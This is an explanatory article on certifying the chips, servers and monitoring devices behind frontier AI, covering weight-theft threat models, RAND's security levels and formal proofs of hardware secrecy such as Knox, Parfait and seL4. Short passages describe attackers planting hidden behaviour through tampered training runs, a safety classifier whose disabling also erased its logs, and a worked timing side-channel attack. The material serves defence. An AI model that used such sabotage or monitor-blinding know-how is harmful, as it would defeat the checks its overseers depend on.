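# Security Certification of the Hardware That Trains, Hosts and Monitors Frontier AI

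## What has to be secured, and against whom

Security certification of AI hardware aims to establish, with evidence an outsider can check, that the chips, servers and monitoring devices behind the most capable AI models are secure. Companies train and run these "frontier" models in data centres full of accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Software protections depend on the hardware, so an attacker who compromises the chip that enforces an access rule can get around the rule.

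Three things in such a data centre need different kinds of protection. The weights must stay secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, explained why theft is attractive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and computing time at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief can also strip out the developer's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights.

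Computation must be unaltered, meaning that the machine runs the program it was given on the right weights and data and returns the true result. An attacker who can change a training run could plant a hidden behaviour in the model or waste months of a rival's work without being noticed. Thiergart argued that this danger grows as competitors catch up, because a state that already has a comparable model gains less from theft and more from sabotage. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also treats malicious modification and sabotage as threats alongside theft. Some early checks exist. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. To support this, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures have so far caught one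 fault, which it calls benign and extremely rare.

Monitoring devices must report accurately without leaking what they observe. They track what accelerators do so that a regulator, a treaty partner or the company's own security team can tell whether, for example, a forbidden training run is under way. These requirements are hard to meet together, because a device close enough to observe the work may also be close enough to copy the weights. The people relying on a monitor must also be able to tell whether it reports nothing because nothing happened or because it is not working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, describes a software case in which traffic from contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology content from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that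 switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they flagged, so an empty log did not show that the traffic was clean.

### The path of the weights through a server

At rest, the weights are files on storage drives, terabytes in size for a frontier model, and a competent operator encrypts them. A stolen drive is then useless without the key, so attackers target the people and systems that hold keys. Attackers can also bypass this protection by stealing a stray copy. Thiergart remarked in 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

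To load the model, the host processor (the general-purpose CPU that runs the operating system and feeds data to the accelerators) reads the files. In a conventional server, it decrypts them into main memory. The unencrypted weights are then accessible to the operating system, the hypervisor (the software a cloud provider uses to divide one machine among customers), the administrators of both, and any intruder who takes over either.

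The weights move from main memory to the accelerator over an interconnect. Large models do not fit on one chip, so the accelerators also exchange data over dedicated links. Unless the hardware encrypts this traffic, someone who can attach a probe to a board or control a switch along the way can read it.

The next place to secure is the accelerator's own memory, which feeds the arithmetic units. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, identifies this memory and the compute cores as places where data is unencrypted during computation, and calls for tamper protection at both. The chip's firmware can access the weights in this memory, and so can the host if the accelerator allows it. An attacker with a laboratory might also be able to access them by opening the chip package.

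The arithmetic units have to work on unencrypted data, because methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model. Encryption can therefore protect more of the data's path, but not all of it. The data remains exposed to whoever designed or manufactured the chip, and to side channels, which are leaks through by-products of computing such as time, power use or radiation.

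Thiergart and colleagues want a design that leaves data unencrypted for as little of its path as possible. Data would arrive encrypted from its origin, only the accelerator would decrypt it, and the accelerator would encrypt it again before the host could access it. Neither the host's administrators nor a wiretapper could then read the data. Commercial accelerators fall short of this design in several ways, one of which helps to explain the field's basic terms.

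### Threat models, trusted parts and kinds of evidence

Calling hardware "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what an attacker is assumed to be able to see, touch and do. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim that a GPU resists a malicious cloud administrator, but the claim does not cover a technician in the same building with a probe.

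The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, and it often includes more than the named product. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, according to the same draft, memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. A flaw in the CPU, which often comes from another manufacturer, can therefore break a security claim about the GPU's memory.

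Engineers can test a rule such as "the host can never read protected accelerator memory" by trying to read the memory in many ways. These tests can find faults, but passing them shows only that the rule held in the cases tried. Even a circuit with two 64-bit inputs has 2^128 input pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

In formal verification, engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do, and software checks a mathematical proof that a model of the design meets it for every input. The proof applies only to the model and the specification as written, so even with a valid proof, the chip may still leak if it differs from the model or if the specification omits something that matters.

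In remote attestation, a particular machine uses a key held in its hardware to sign a report of what hardware and code it is running, and a distant party checks the signature. This identifies the firmware but is not evidence that the firmware is free of flaws.

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product met stated requirements under a stated evaluation. The evaluators may have used tests, proofs, document reviews or attempted break-ins, so the amount of evidence behind a certificate can vary widely. Its value also depends on what the requirements left out.

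### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone might steal weights. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. Several involve the hardware directly, including side-channel attacks, wiretaps, the penetration of physical protections and compromised equipment from suppliers. Some vectors are cheap enough for almost anyone to use, and RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device. Most of the vectors had been used in documented real-world cases. For a few, the team relied on experts who vouched for cases that remain secret.

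The team then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection needed against the class with the same number and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Modern devices with a root of trust, the small component that holds a device's keys and checks the first code it runs |
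| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; encryption in transit; managed keys |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Dedicated devices for weights; interfaces that hinder copying; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing (work inside a trusted execution environment); hardware limits on output rate; four layers |
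| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; side-channel defences; eight layers |

In practice SL3 is mostly organisational. The company reduces the number of people who can access the weights, requires them to use software that hampers copying, and hires an elite outside team to attack the system, including from an insider's position. SL3 involves few hardware measures beyond careful sourcing of chips. At SL4 the company can no longer assume that general-purpose hardware is trustworthy, and at SL5 the requirements extend to the circuits. For instance, a model at SL5 should take constant time to answer, so that an attacker learns nothing from the delay. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with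 a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of a state's infrastructure.

RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher security levels. It describes an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible".

The levels rest on expert judgement, which is weakest where hardware matters most. For every vector and attacker class, the team recorded a feasibility score from 1 to 5, roughly the middle of the opinions it had collected. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about states, and side channels were among the most disputed items. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Eight of the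 vectors were scored as infeasible for the three weaker classes and feasible for the two strongest, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have considered them. RAND also warns against judging safety by the price of an attack, because a state that has already paid to develop a technique can reuse it at little extra cost.

RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and they cover only theft. A company that says it has reached SL4 is giving an assessment of how well it guards against theft, not citing a certificate. That assessment doesn't cover the integrity of its computations or whether its monitors report accurately.

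### Which level developers have reached

The most direct public estimate of frontier developers' security on RAND's scale is a personal one by Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft. In May 2025 she guessed that most developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, a few might be starting on SL4, and some were much further behind. She stressed that no one states this publicly.

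Anthropic has made more recent statements using its own scale, whose ASL-3 standard differs from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. According to rud.is, the August 2026 risk report limits the scope of the ASL-3 protections to criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, and excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor). The company says that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers. On RAND's scale, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections would be roughly SL3 without part of the insider threat, though the two sets of requirements do not correspond neatly.

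Two months later Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under "extreme security practices", including operation cut off from outside networks. It built them mainly to learn how much these practices would reduce productivity, and paid less attention to physical security. In May it had been sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Google DeepMind's safety framework does use RAND's scale. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety commitments, the framework recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities. The recommendation is for future models and does not amount to a claim that Google DeepMind has reached those levels.

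All of this is self-description or informed guesswork, and no outside evaluator's findings support it. It does consistently suggest that SL5 is not yet available. Nevo, first author on RAND's report, writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation, and the task force aims only to make SL5 available as an option by 2028 or 2029.

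### The chain of claims

To certify hardware, an evaluator has to support four claims: the security property is the right one, the design has that property, the manufactured chip matches the design, and the installed system keeps the property through years of updates, repairs and staff changes.

Each claim can fail while the other three hold. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to carry data out. A chip that correctly checks every operation for authorisation would still allow this, because the property was wrong. Even if the property is right, the designer may have made a mistake in the circuit, or someone at the factory may have altered a correct design. And a sound chip can sit in a server whose operator turned off a protection during a repair and forgot to turn it back on.

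Strong evidence for one claim does little to offset weak evidence for another. If an evaluator is 95 per cent confident in each of the four claims, and errors in them are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95^4, or about 81 per cent. A perfect proof that the design has the property raises that only to about 86 per cent, because doubts remain about the specification, the factory and the data centre.

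## How a security property of a chip is proved

Mathematical proof can support one claim in the chain behind a certificate, namely that a chip's design has the stated security property. Engineers start from the RTL (register-transfer level), which describes the chip as registers and the logic between them. Software later generates the circuit from this description. Engineers turn the RTL into a mathematical model, specify what an attacker can observe, and state the security property in terms of those observations. They then use software to search for a counterexample or a proof.

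A password check is small enough to take through these steps by hand. Suppose a chip stores an 8-byte secret. When someone submits a guess, the chip compares the two byte by byte and stops at the first byte that differs. Programmers call this early exit, and they use it to save time.

### The circuit as a state machine

A digital chip works in clock cycles. On each cycle, its logic takes the inputs and the current contents of all registers and memories (the state), and computes the next state and the outputs. A starting state and one function therefore describe the whole chip:

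step(state, inputs) = (next state, outputs)

Tools such as the open-source program Yosys extract this function from the RTL. For the password check, the state consists of the secret (64 bits), the guess (64 bits), a 3-bit counter *i* for the current position, and two single bits that drive output wires, *done* and *match*. The counter and both wires start at 0. On each cycle:

- If byte *i* of the guess differs from byte *i* of the secret, the circuit sets *done* to 1 and leaves *match* at 0.
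- If the bytes agree and *i* is at the last position, the circuit sets both *done* and *match* to 1.
- Otherwise, it adds 1 to *i*.

These 133 bits allow about 10^40 states, far too many to list. Proof tools instead treat the secret and the guess as unknowns and work with formulas that each represent a vast set of states.

The obvious property to prove is functional correctness, which means that whenever *done* is 1, *match* is 1 if and only if the guess equals the secret. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Here, the invariant is that while *done* is 0, the guess and the secret agree on all bytes before position *i*. If the circuit stops at a mismatch, the guess is wrong and *match* is 0. If it gets through the last byte without a mismatch, all eight bytes agree and *match* is 1. The circuit is therefore correct for every secret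 and every guess.

It also leaks the secret through timing. The table compares it with a constant-time version, which always checks all eight bytes before it answers.

| Guess | Answer | Cycles with early exit | Cycles in constant time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First byte wrong | No | 1 | 8 |
| First byte right, second wrong | No | 2 | 8 |
| Only the last byte wrong | No | 8 | 8 |
| All bytes right | Yes | 8 | 8 |

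An attacker who can count cycles can work out the secret one byte at a time, because a correct byte delays the refusal. The last byte doesn't affect the timing, but the attacker knows it is right when the guess is accepted. Each of the eight bytes has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, which take about two thousandths of a second at a million guesses per second. Without the timing, the attacker might need all 256^8 guesses, or about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take more than 500,000 years at the same rate.

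### Noninterference compares two runs

The correctness proof missed the leak because its specification covers only the answer, while the attacker also observes when the answer comes. Let Obs(s, p) stand for everything the attacker observes when the secret is s and the public input, here the guess, is p. To capture timing, let it be the value of *done* on every cycle. Noninterference is then the requirement that, for all secrets s1 and s2 and every public input p:

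Obs(s1, p) = Obs(s2, p)

In other words, changing the secret never changes anything the attacker can observe.

No single run can show that a circuit violates this requirement. A refusal after three cycles is harmless if it would have come after three cycles whatever the secret was. A requirement of this kind, which applies to the whole set of a system's possible runs, is called a hyperproperty (Clarkson and Schneider, *Hyperproperties*, 2009). Access control is simpler, because one forbidden access in one run breaks the rule. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on a control module of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. In simulation, 30 of 31 test requests reached the units behind the module without a privilege check. Each of those runs is a counterexample by itself, although the rest of a chip might still block such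 requests before they reach the module.

Most verification tools also examine one run at a time. To check noninterference with them, engineers join two copies of the circuit into a larger one. They feed both copies the same guess but let each have any secret. They add a wire, *bad*, that switches to 1 if the two *done* wires ever differ. Noninterference becomes the statement "*bad* is always 0", which is an ordinary invariant of the double circuit. The double circuit has twice as many state bits, which squares the number of possible states.

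For the early-exit circuit, a tool finds a counterexample within one cycle. The guess is eight zero bytes, the first secret begins with a zero byte but differs from the guess later, and the second secret begins with a nonzero byte. The second copy stops after one cycle while the first continues, so *bad* becomes 1.

The constant-time circuit passes. It has an extra bit, *diff*, which changes from 0 to 1 when any pair of bytes differs. The counter goes up on every cycle whether or not the bytes match, and the circuit waits until after the eighth comparison to set *done* to 1 and use *diff* to set *match*. The proof needs one invariant, that both copies have the same *i* and the same *done*. This is true at the start, and the next values of *i* and *done* depend only on their current values. So if the copies agree on one cycle, they agree on the next, and *bad* always stays at 0. The proof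 fails for the early-exit circuit because the next value of *done* also depends on a byte of the secret.

The attacker can also read *match*, but if Obs includes it, even the constant-time circuit fails, because a given guess produces a 1 for one secret and a 0 for all others. Any useful password check would fail in the same way, since it has to reveal whether the guess is right. Engineers can repair the definition by comparing two secrets only when the guess is right for both or wrong for both. The constant-time circuit satisfies this weaker requirement. The early-exit circuit still violates it, because the guess in the counterexample is wrong for both secrets.

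### Three ways to get a proof

In model checking, software explores every state the circuit can reach and looks for one that violates the property. It needs little human help and produces a counterexample when the property fails. The password check is an easy case because it finishes within eight cycles. In a real chip, each additional register bit can double the number of states, and each cycle adds another layer to the formulas that represent them. Engineers can limit the search to a fixed number of cycles, but the result then proves nothing about later cycles.

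In theorem proving, an engineer constructs the argument in a system such as Coq or F*, and the software checks every step. The number of states no longer matters much. The invariant for the constant-time circuit works just as well for a secret of 8,000 bytes, and one general proof can cover every length. The limit is expert labour, because someone has to find the right invariants, and in a processor these must relate many internal registers on every cycle. A change to the design can also require repairs to the proof.

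Information-flow tracking labels every signal "secret" or "public". The simplest rule labels a gate's output secret if any input is secret. If no secret label reaches a wire the attacker can observe, noninterference holds for that wire. In the early-exit circuit, the secret label spreads through the comparison to *done*, so the tool raises an alarm. In the constant-time circuit, *done* depends only on the counter and stays public. *match* still becomes secret, and the designer has to mark it as a permitted release.

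This method needs only one copy of the circuit, and a simple version makes a single pass over the gates, so it can handle large designs. However, it loses precision as designs grow. For example, the exclusive-or of a secret bit with itself is always 0, which reveals nothing, yet the simple rule labels the result secret. In a processor that uses the same registers for secret and public data at different times, such false alarms can spread until nearly every signal is labeled secret. More precise rules account for the values signals can actually have, but working those out runs into the same state problem as model checking.

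### Why a correct refinement can leak

Designers usually develop a system in stages, from an abstract specification to a detailed implementation. An implementation refines a specification if the specification permits everything the implementation can do. Refinement preserves every property of single runs. If a bad event cannot occur in any run of the specification, it cannot occur in the implementation's runs, which are a subset of them.

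Refinement can destroy secrecy, as an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows. A specification permits a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Someone who sees the output cannot be certain of the secret, because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit does only what the specification permits, so it is a valid refinement, but it reveals the secret. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* attributes the problem to defining refinement as a subset of permitted runs, since removing runs can remove the alternatives that hid the secret. McIver and Morgan deny that this is a paradox, and note that ordinary refinement does not preserve execution speed either.

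The two-run requirement used for the password check still holds when runs are removed, because this cannot create a new pair that disagrees. In hardware, the problem is observations that the specification leaves out. A specification of the password check contains only a yes or no answer, with no clock. Both circuits always give the right answer, so both refine the specification, but the early-exit circuit adds a delay that depends on the secret.

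Every level of a design can expose new information to an attacker. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) describes an implementation of Kyber, an encryption scheme, whose source code avoided branches that depend on secrets, but the Clang compiler introduced one as an optimisation. Even if the compiler introduces no leak, the processor can. On the ARM Cortex-M3, the time a multiplication takes depends on the numbers involved, so code that multiplies secrets can leak them. Proofs about cryptographic software usually assume a list of what the processor leaks (a leakage contract), and they hold only on chips that match the list.

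### Information-preserving refinement

A stronger form of refinement would guarantee that any secret the specification protects is also protected at the wires. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) develops one for hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM is a separate device that holds a secret, such as the key to encrypted files, and performs a few fixed operations with it. An attacker who takes over the host computer can use the device but cannot copy the key.

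Plain noninterference does not suit these devices, since their outputs have to depend on their secrets. A digital signature, for example, depends on the signing key. Information-preserving refinement instead requires that the device's wires reveal nothing beyond the answers its specification permits. The definition compares two worlds:

- In the real world, the attacker controls the device's input wires and reads its output wires on every clock cycle. An honest user goes through a *driver*, a program that translates an operation such as "sign this message" into signals on the wires.
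- In the ideal world, there is no device, only the specification. An honest user calls its operations directly. The attacker's signals go to an *emulator*, a program that can call those operations but cannot see the secrets behind them.

The device satisfies the definition if some emulator makes the two worlds indistinguishable, whatever signals the attacker sends. The attacker could then have obtained exactly the same signals by running the emulator without the device, so the wires reveal nothing beyond the permitted answers. The idea comes from cryptography, where zero-knowledge proofs have a similar definition.

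For the constant-time password check, an emulator only has to wait eight cycles, query the specification to see whether the guess is right, and output the answer. No such emulator exists for the early-exit check, which stops at the first wrong digit. Athalye gives the example of a stored PIN of 1337 and the guesses 1234 and 0000. The specification returns the same error for both, but the device takes longer to reject 1234 because its first digit is right. The emulator has no access to the PIN, so it cannot reproduce both delays.

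The emulator must also be efficient. With unlimited computing power, it could calculate the private key from the public one and imitate a device that leaks it, so the leaky device would pass. Athalye and colleagues checked by hand that their emulators do nothing of this kind; their software does not verify this.

### Knox

Knox, the framework in the 2022 paper, applies this definition to a device's complete hardware and software together. The developer writes the emulator, which usually runs a second copy of the circuit filled with dummy data and inserts the specification's answer at the right moment. Knox then steps the real circuit and the emulator through all reachable states and compares their outputs on every cycle. Writing an invariant for a whole processor by hand would be infeasible, so the developer gives Knox hints about how to split or simplify cases. A wrong hint can make the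 check fail or run forever but cannot make a false proof succeed.

The team verified three devices: one that releases a backup secret in exchange for a PIN, one that hashes passwords with a stored secret, and a token that generates one-time login codes. They found errors that testing could easily have missed. In the PIN device, the processor took longer to record a wrong guess than to reset the guess counter after a right one. An attacker could have cut the power between those two moments to keep wrong guesses from counting, and so got around the ten-guess limit. The code gave correct answers and recovered properly from power cuts, so both properties could have been proved, but it was insecure because the time at which the device saved its result depended on the secret.

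Another leak revealed whether the password hasher had performed an odd or even number of operations. The login token used a remainder calculation whose duration depended on secret data. Verification also found an ordinary hardware fault, in which a circuit for computing hashes could receive an unintended command just after start-up. Fixing such problems and making the design easier to verify made the token's main operation only 14 per cent slower.

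Knox could not handle public-key cryptography, which many commercial HSMs perform. The specification of a digital signature is a short piece of mathematics, but the device runs heavily optimised code on a processor. The automatic solver could not prove in one step that the device matched the specification.

### Parfait

Two years later, *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, by Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, divided the gap into smaller ones. The paper proved that information-preserving refinement is transitive: if level B securely implements level A, and C securely implements B, then C securely implements A. Its framework, Parfait, uses five levels: the specification, code in a language designed for proofs, C code, assembly code, and the circuit with its software in memory.

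The developer proves in F* that the first version of the code matches the specification, and can reuse proofs from HACL*, a verified cryptography library. Compilers with their own correctness proofs translate the code to C and then to assembly. The developer then uses an improved version of Knox to check the circuit against the assembly. The four levels above the circuit treat a whole command as a single step and do not model time. The circuit does, so the Knox check catches a delay that depends on a secret, whether the programmer, the compiler or the processor introduced it.

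That check is also the hardest. The certificate-signing device, which Knox could not have handled, takes tens of millions of cycles to produce one signature. Solvers failed when they compared the assembly and the circuit only at the end, so Parfait runs the two side by side and stops frequently to prove that corresponding registers hold the same value. It then replaces the two formulas for that value with one fresh symbol, which keeps later solver queries short. A complete check involves hundreds of millions of these small queries.

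The table lists the verified devices. The specification counts exclude standard definitions of cryptographic functions, and the proof counts for Parfait exclude proofs from existing libraries.

| Device and processor | Specification (lines) | Software (lines) | Hardware (lines) | Proof (lines) | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox: PIN backup, PicoRV32 | 32 | 190 | 2,670 | 470 | 3.6 hours |
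| Knox: password hasher, PicoRV32 | 5 | 240 | 3,020 | 650 | 1.3 hours |
| Knox: login token, PicoRV32 | 10 | 360 | 2,950 | 830 | 0.9 hours |
| Parfait: certificate signer, Ibex | 40 | 2,300 | 13,500 | 810 | 80 hours |
| Parfait: certificate signer, PicoRV32 | 40 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 810 | 100 hours |
| Parfait: password hasher, Ibex | 30 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 510 | 6 minutes |
| Parfait: password hasher, PicoRV32 | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 510 | 8 minutes |

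Checking time depended far more on the length of the computation than on the size of the circuit. The signer took longer to check on PicoRV32, the simpler processor, because the same work needs more cycles there. The password hasher runs for only hundreds of thousands of cycles, and checking it took minutes on either processor.

The proof lets an auditor of the signer on Ibex concentrate on a 40-line specification and a 100-line driver instead of almost 16,000 lines of code and circuit description. Any mistake in the specification or driver carries over to the device.

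Athalye and colleagues, who built Parfait, report that adding the password hasher to the framework took two hours of work, and that moving to the second processor took another two hours and ten new lines of proof. They developed the first application and the first processor platform together with the framework and do not report how much work that took, so the effort an outside team would need to start from nothing is unknown.

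Verification also made the signer slow. It produces 1.1 signatures per second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial devices, although these use different processors and software. Most of the slowdown comes from the verified compiler. The same code compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, produces 8.1 signatures per second.

### What the proofs exclude

Both frameworks assume an attacker who has taken over the host computer and can set and read the device's digital wires on every cycle. They exclude physical attacks and leaks through power use, radiation and temperature. Within that threat model, the evidence is unusually strong because it covers the exact software image running on the exact circuit design. A change to either requires running the check again.

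The proofs also depend on the tools being correct. Parfait's trusted computing base includes the F* and Coq proof systems, the automatic solver Z3, and the software that translates the circuit into a mathematical model. Parfait connects the results from the different tools with an argument on paper that no machine has checked. One of the two verified compilers has only a partial proof, again on paper.

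The definition requires a specification whose outputs are fully predictable, so it excludes devices that contain a true random number generator, a common component of HSMs. In an MIT thesis, Zhao (2024) proposed an extended definition that allows randomness.

The processors are simple. Ibex, which comes from the open-source root of trust OpenTitan, executes instructions in order in a two-stage pipeline. Even so, the team replaced its multiplier and removed a type of reset signal that their tools did not support, so the proof applies to a modified Ibex. Fast server processors reorder instructions and start some before it is clear whether they will be needed. Athalye and colleagues say that verifying such processors would require new ideas and techniques.

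## How much of the AI hardware stack has been proved

Researchers and companies have published machine-checked proofs for arithmetic circuits, small security devices, isolation kernels and cryptographic software, and an AI server contains all of these. Nobody appears to have published a security proof for a complete commercial accelerator, its driver or its compiler. Vendors may have unpublished proofs, but outsiders can't use those as evidence.

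Many of the published proofs cover only functional correctness, which, as the early-exit password check showed, does not rule out leaks.

### seL4, the best-measured case

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system reduced to the few jobs that keep programs apart: dividing up memory and processor time, and controlling which programs can communicate. An operator could use such a kernel to isolate a monitoring program from the software it watches.

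Klein and colleagues, who published the original proof in 2009, reported that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof, written in the Isabelle proof assistant, ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took roughly 2.2 person-years, and proving it took about 20. About nine of those 20 went into general tools and libraries, and the team estimated that proving a similar kernel would take only six person-years. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof began, and the proof found another 144.

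The 2009 proof showed functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what a much shorter specification permits. The team proved security properties later. In 2011 it proved integrity, which ensures that a program cannot change data it has no authority to change, and in 2013 it proved confidentiality, as a form of noninterference. Both proofs took less effort than the original because the team could reason mostly about the specification and rely on the 2009 proof to connect it to the code. Also in 2013, the team checked the compiled kernel against the C code, which removed the compiler from the trusted computing base.

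The proofs assume that the processor behaves as documented and that the assembly code, start-up code and cache management are correct. They cover a kernel running on a single processor core. The confidentiality proof excludes timing, which researchers address separately as "time protection".

The seL4 proofs also assume that any device able to read and write main memory without going through the processor is switched off or well behaved. This assumption matters more for AI because accelerators depend on this ability, called direct memory access, to fetch weights and data. An operator who ran seL4 on a GPU server would therefore need separate hardware to limit which memory the GPU can reach, and would have to configure it correctly. The kernel's proof covers neither that hardware nor its configuration.

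### Proofs layer by layer

Arithmetic units have the longest record of proof. In 1994 a division error in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million, and chipmakers began to take proof seriously. AMD engineers and academic colleagues proved that the division algorithm in AMD's K5 processor was correct, and Intel later replaced much of the testing of its arithmetic circuits with proof. Arithmetic suits proof because a public standard defines the right answer. The matrix units in accelerators are harder for outsiders to check because vendors do not fully document how these units round intermediate sums, and researchers have had to work it out by experiment. None of these proofs shows that the time or power a calculation uses does not depend on the numbers in it.

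The work closest to a verified root of trust is by Athalye and colleagues, who used Knox and Parfait to verify devices. Their proofs cover timing, but not the random number generator or physical defences of a commercial product.

Accelerator firmware has received a weaker kind of proof. NVIDIA began trying the programming language SPARK in 2018 and now writes some of its security-critical firmware in it. SPARK programmers add "contracts" that state what each routine requires and guarantees, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets them. Most industrial users, including NVIDIA, concentrate on showing that the program cannot fail in certain ways, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Attackers often exploit such errors, so ruling them out is valuable. But firmware without these errors could still contain logic that sends the weights to the wrong place.

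Proofs about hypervisors and similar isolation software come closer to what a data centre needs. In 2021 Li and colleagues at Columbia University published SeKVM, a version of the Linux hypervisor KVM. They moved the code that protects customers' virtual machines into a small core and proved that this core keeps each machine's data confidential and intact even if an attacker controls the rest of Linux. In 2022, with colleagues at Arm, they did something similar for a prototype of the firmware in Arm's confidential computing architecture, which isolates virtual machines from the hypervisor. In 2023 Arm's own engineers proved properties of the firmware's specification in a theorem prover, but examined its C code with a model checker, which searches only up to fixed limits. This approach took less effort to repeat as the code changed, but gave weaker assurance about the code.

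In December 2025 Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that separates cloud customers' virtual machines on its Graviton5 servers, and said it had formally verified the isolation. Graviton5 is a CPU, so the claim does not cover the memory of an attached accelerator.

Researchers have proved the design of a protocol for the link between host and accelerator, but not the products that use it. A device such as a GPU uses this protocol, an industry standard called SPDM, to prove its identity to the host and agree on encryption keys. Cremers, Dax and Naska modelled version 1.2 and found that an attacker could combine two of its modes to pass as a genuine device. They then proved that a corrected version blocks this attack. A GPU could still be open to attack if its firmware implements the corrected protocol badly.

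The best-known verified compiler, CompCert, translates C for ordinary processors. Programs for accelerators go through the vendors' own compilers, which have no comparable published proof. Accelerator drivers, which are large and change often, have none either. Thiergart and colleagues propose making secrecy depend less on the driver by encrypting data on its way to and from the accelerator. A faulty driver would then handle only ciphertext, although it could still disrupt the computation.

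| Layer | Published proof | Property | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | Units in AMD and Intel processors | Correct results | Timing and power leaks; accelerators' matrix units |
| Root of trust | Knox and Parfait devices | Security, including timing | Random number generators; physical attack |
| Accelerator firmware | NVIDIA code in SPARK | Mostly absence of run-time errors | Whether the firmware keeps weights secret |
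| Isolation kernels, hypervisors | seL4, SeKVM, Arm's firmware, Nitro Isolation Engine | Correctness and isolation | The hardware underneath |
| Host-to-device link | Corrected SPDM 1.2 | Security of the protocol's design | Its firmware and circuits |
| Compiler | CompCert | Correct translation | Compilers for accelerators |
| Driver | None found for an accelerator | – | All of it |
| Whole accelerator | None found | – | All of it |

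The table is less encouraging than the number of filled rows suggests. The proofs concern different products, and no server contains all of them.

### What AI-assisted proof has achieved

At seL4's rate, a million lines of code would take more than 2,000 person-years to prove, so proving most of the stack was impractical while people wrote the proofs. AI is making it more practical. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a RAND study, published in June 2026, on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. One of RAND's centres also conceived and funded HighVoltage, a trial of AI-assisted proof on widely used software.

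*High Voltage*, by the verification company Galois, describes a plan to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that two machines use to agree on keys for WireGuard, a system for encrypted network connections. Galois will use an established set of tools for proving C programs correct in Rocq (formerly Coq). A second company, Math, Inc., will attempt the same task in Lean, a newer proof language whose tools for C are less mature. Each aims to show, in days or weeks instead of person-years, that the code follows the protocol's specification and makes no memory errors. If they fail, they will document what stopped them. *High Voltage* reports no results.

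A larger project has since succeeded on comparable code. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind verified the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people and models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. The goals included keeping messages protected before and after an attacker temporarily takes over a phone. Agents then wrote the proofs, audited them and flagged about one per cent of the codebase for people to check. The work took four weeks.

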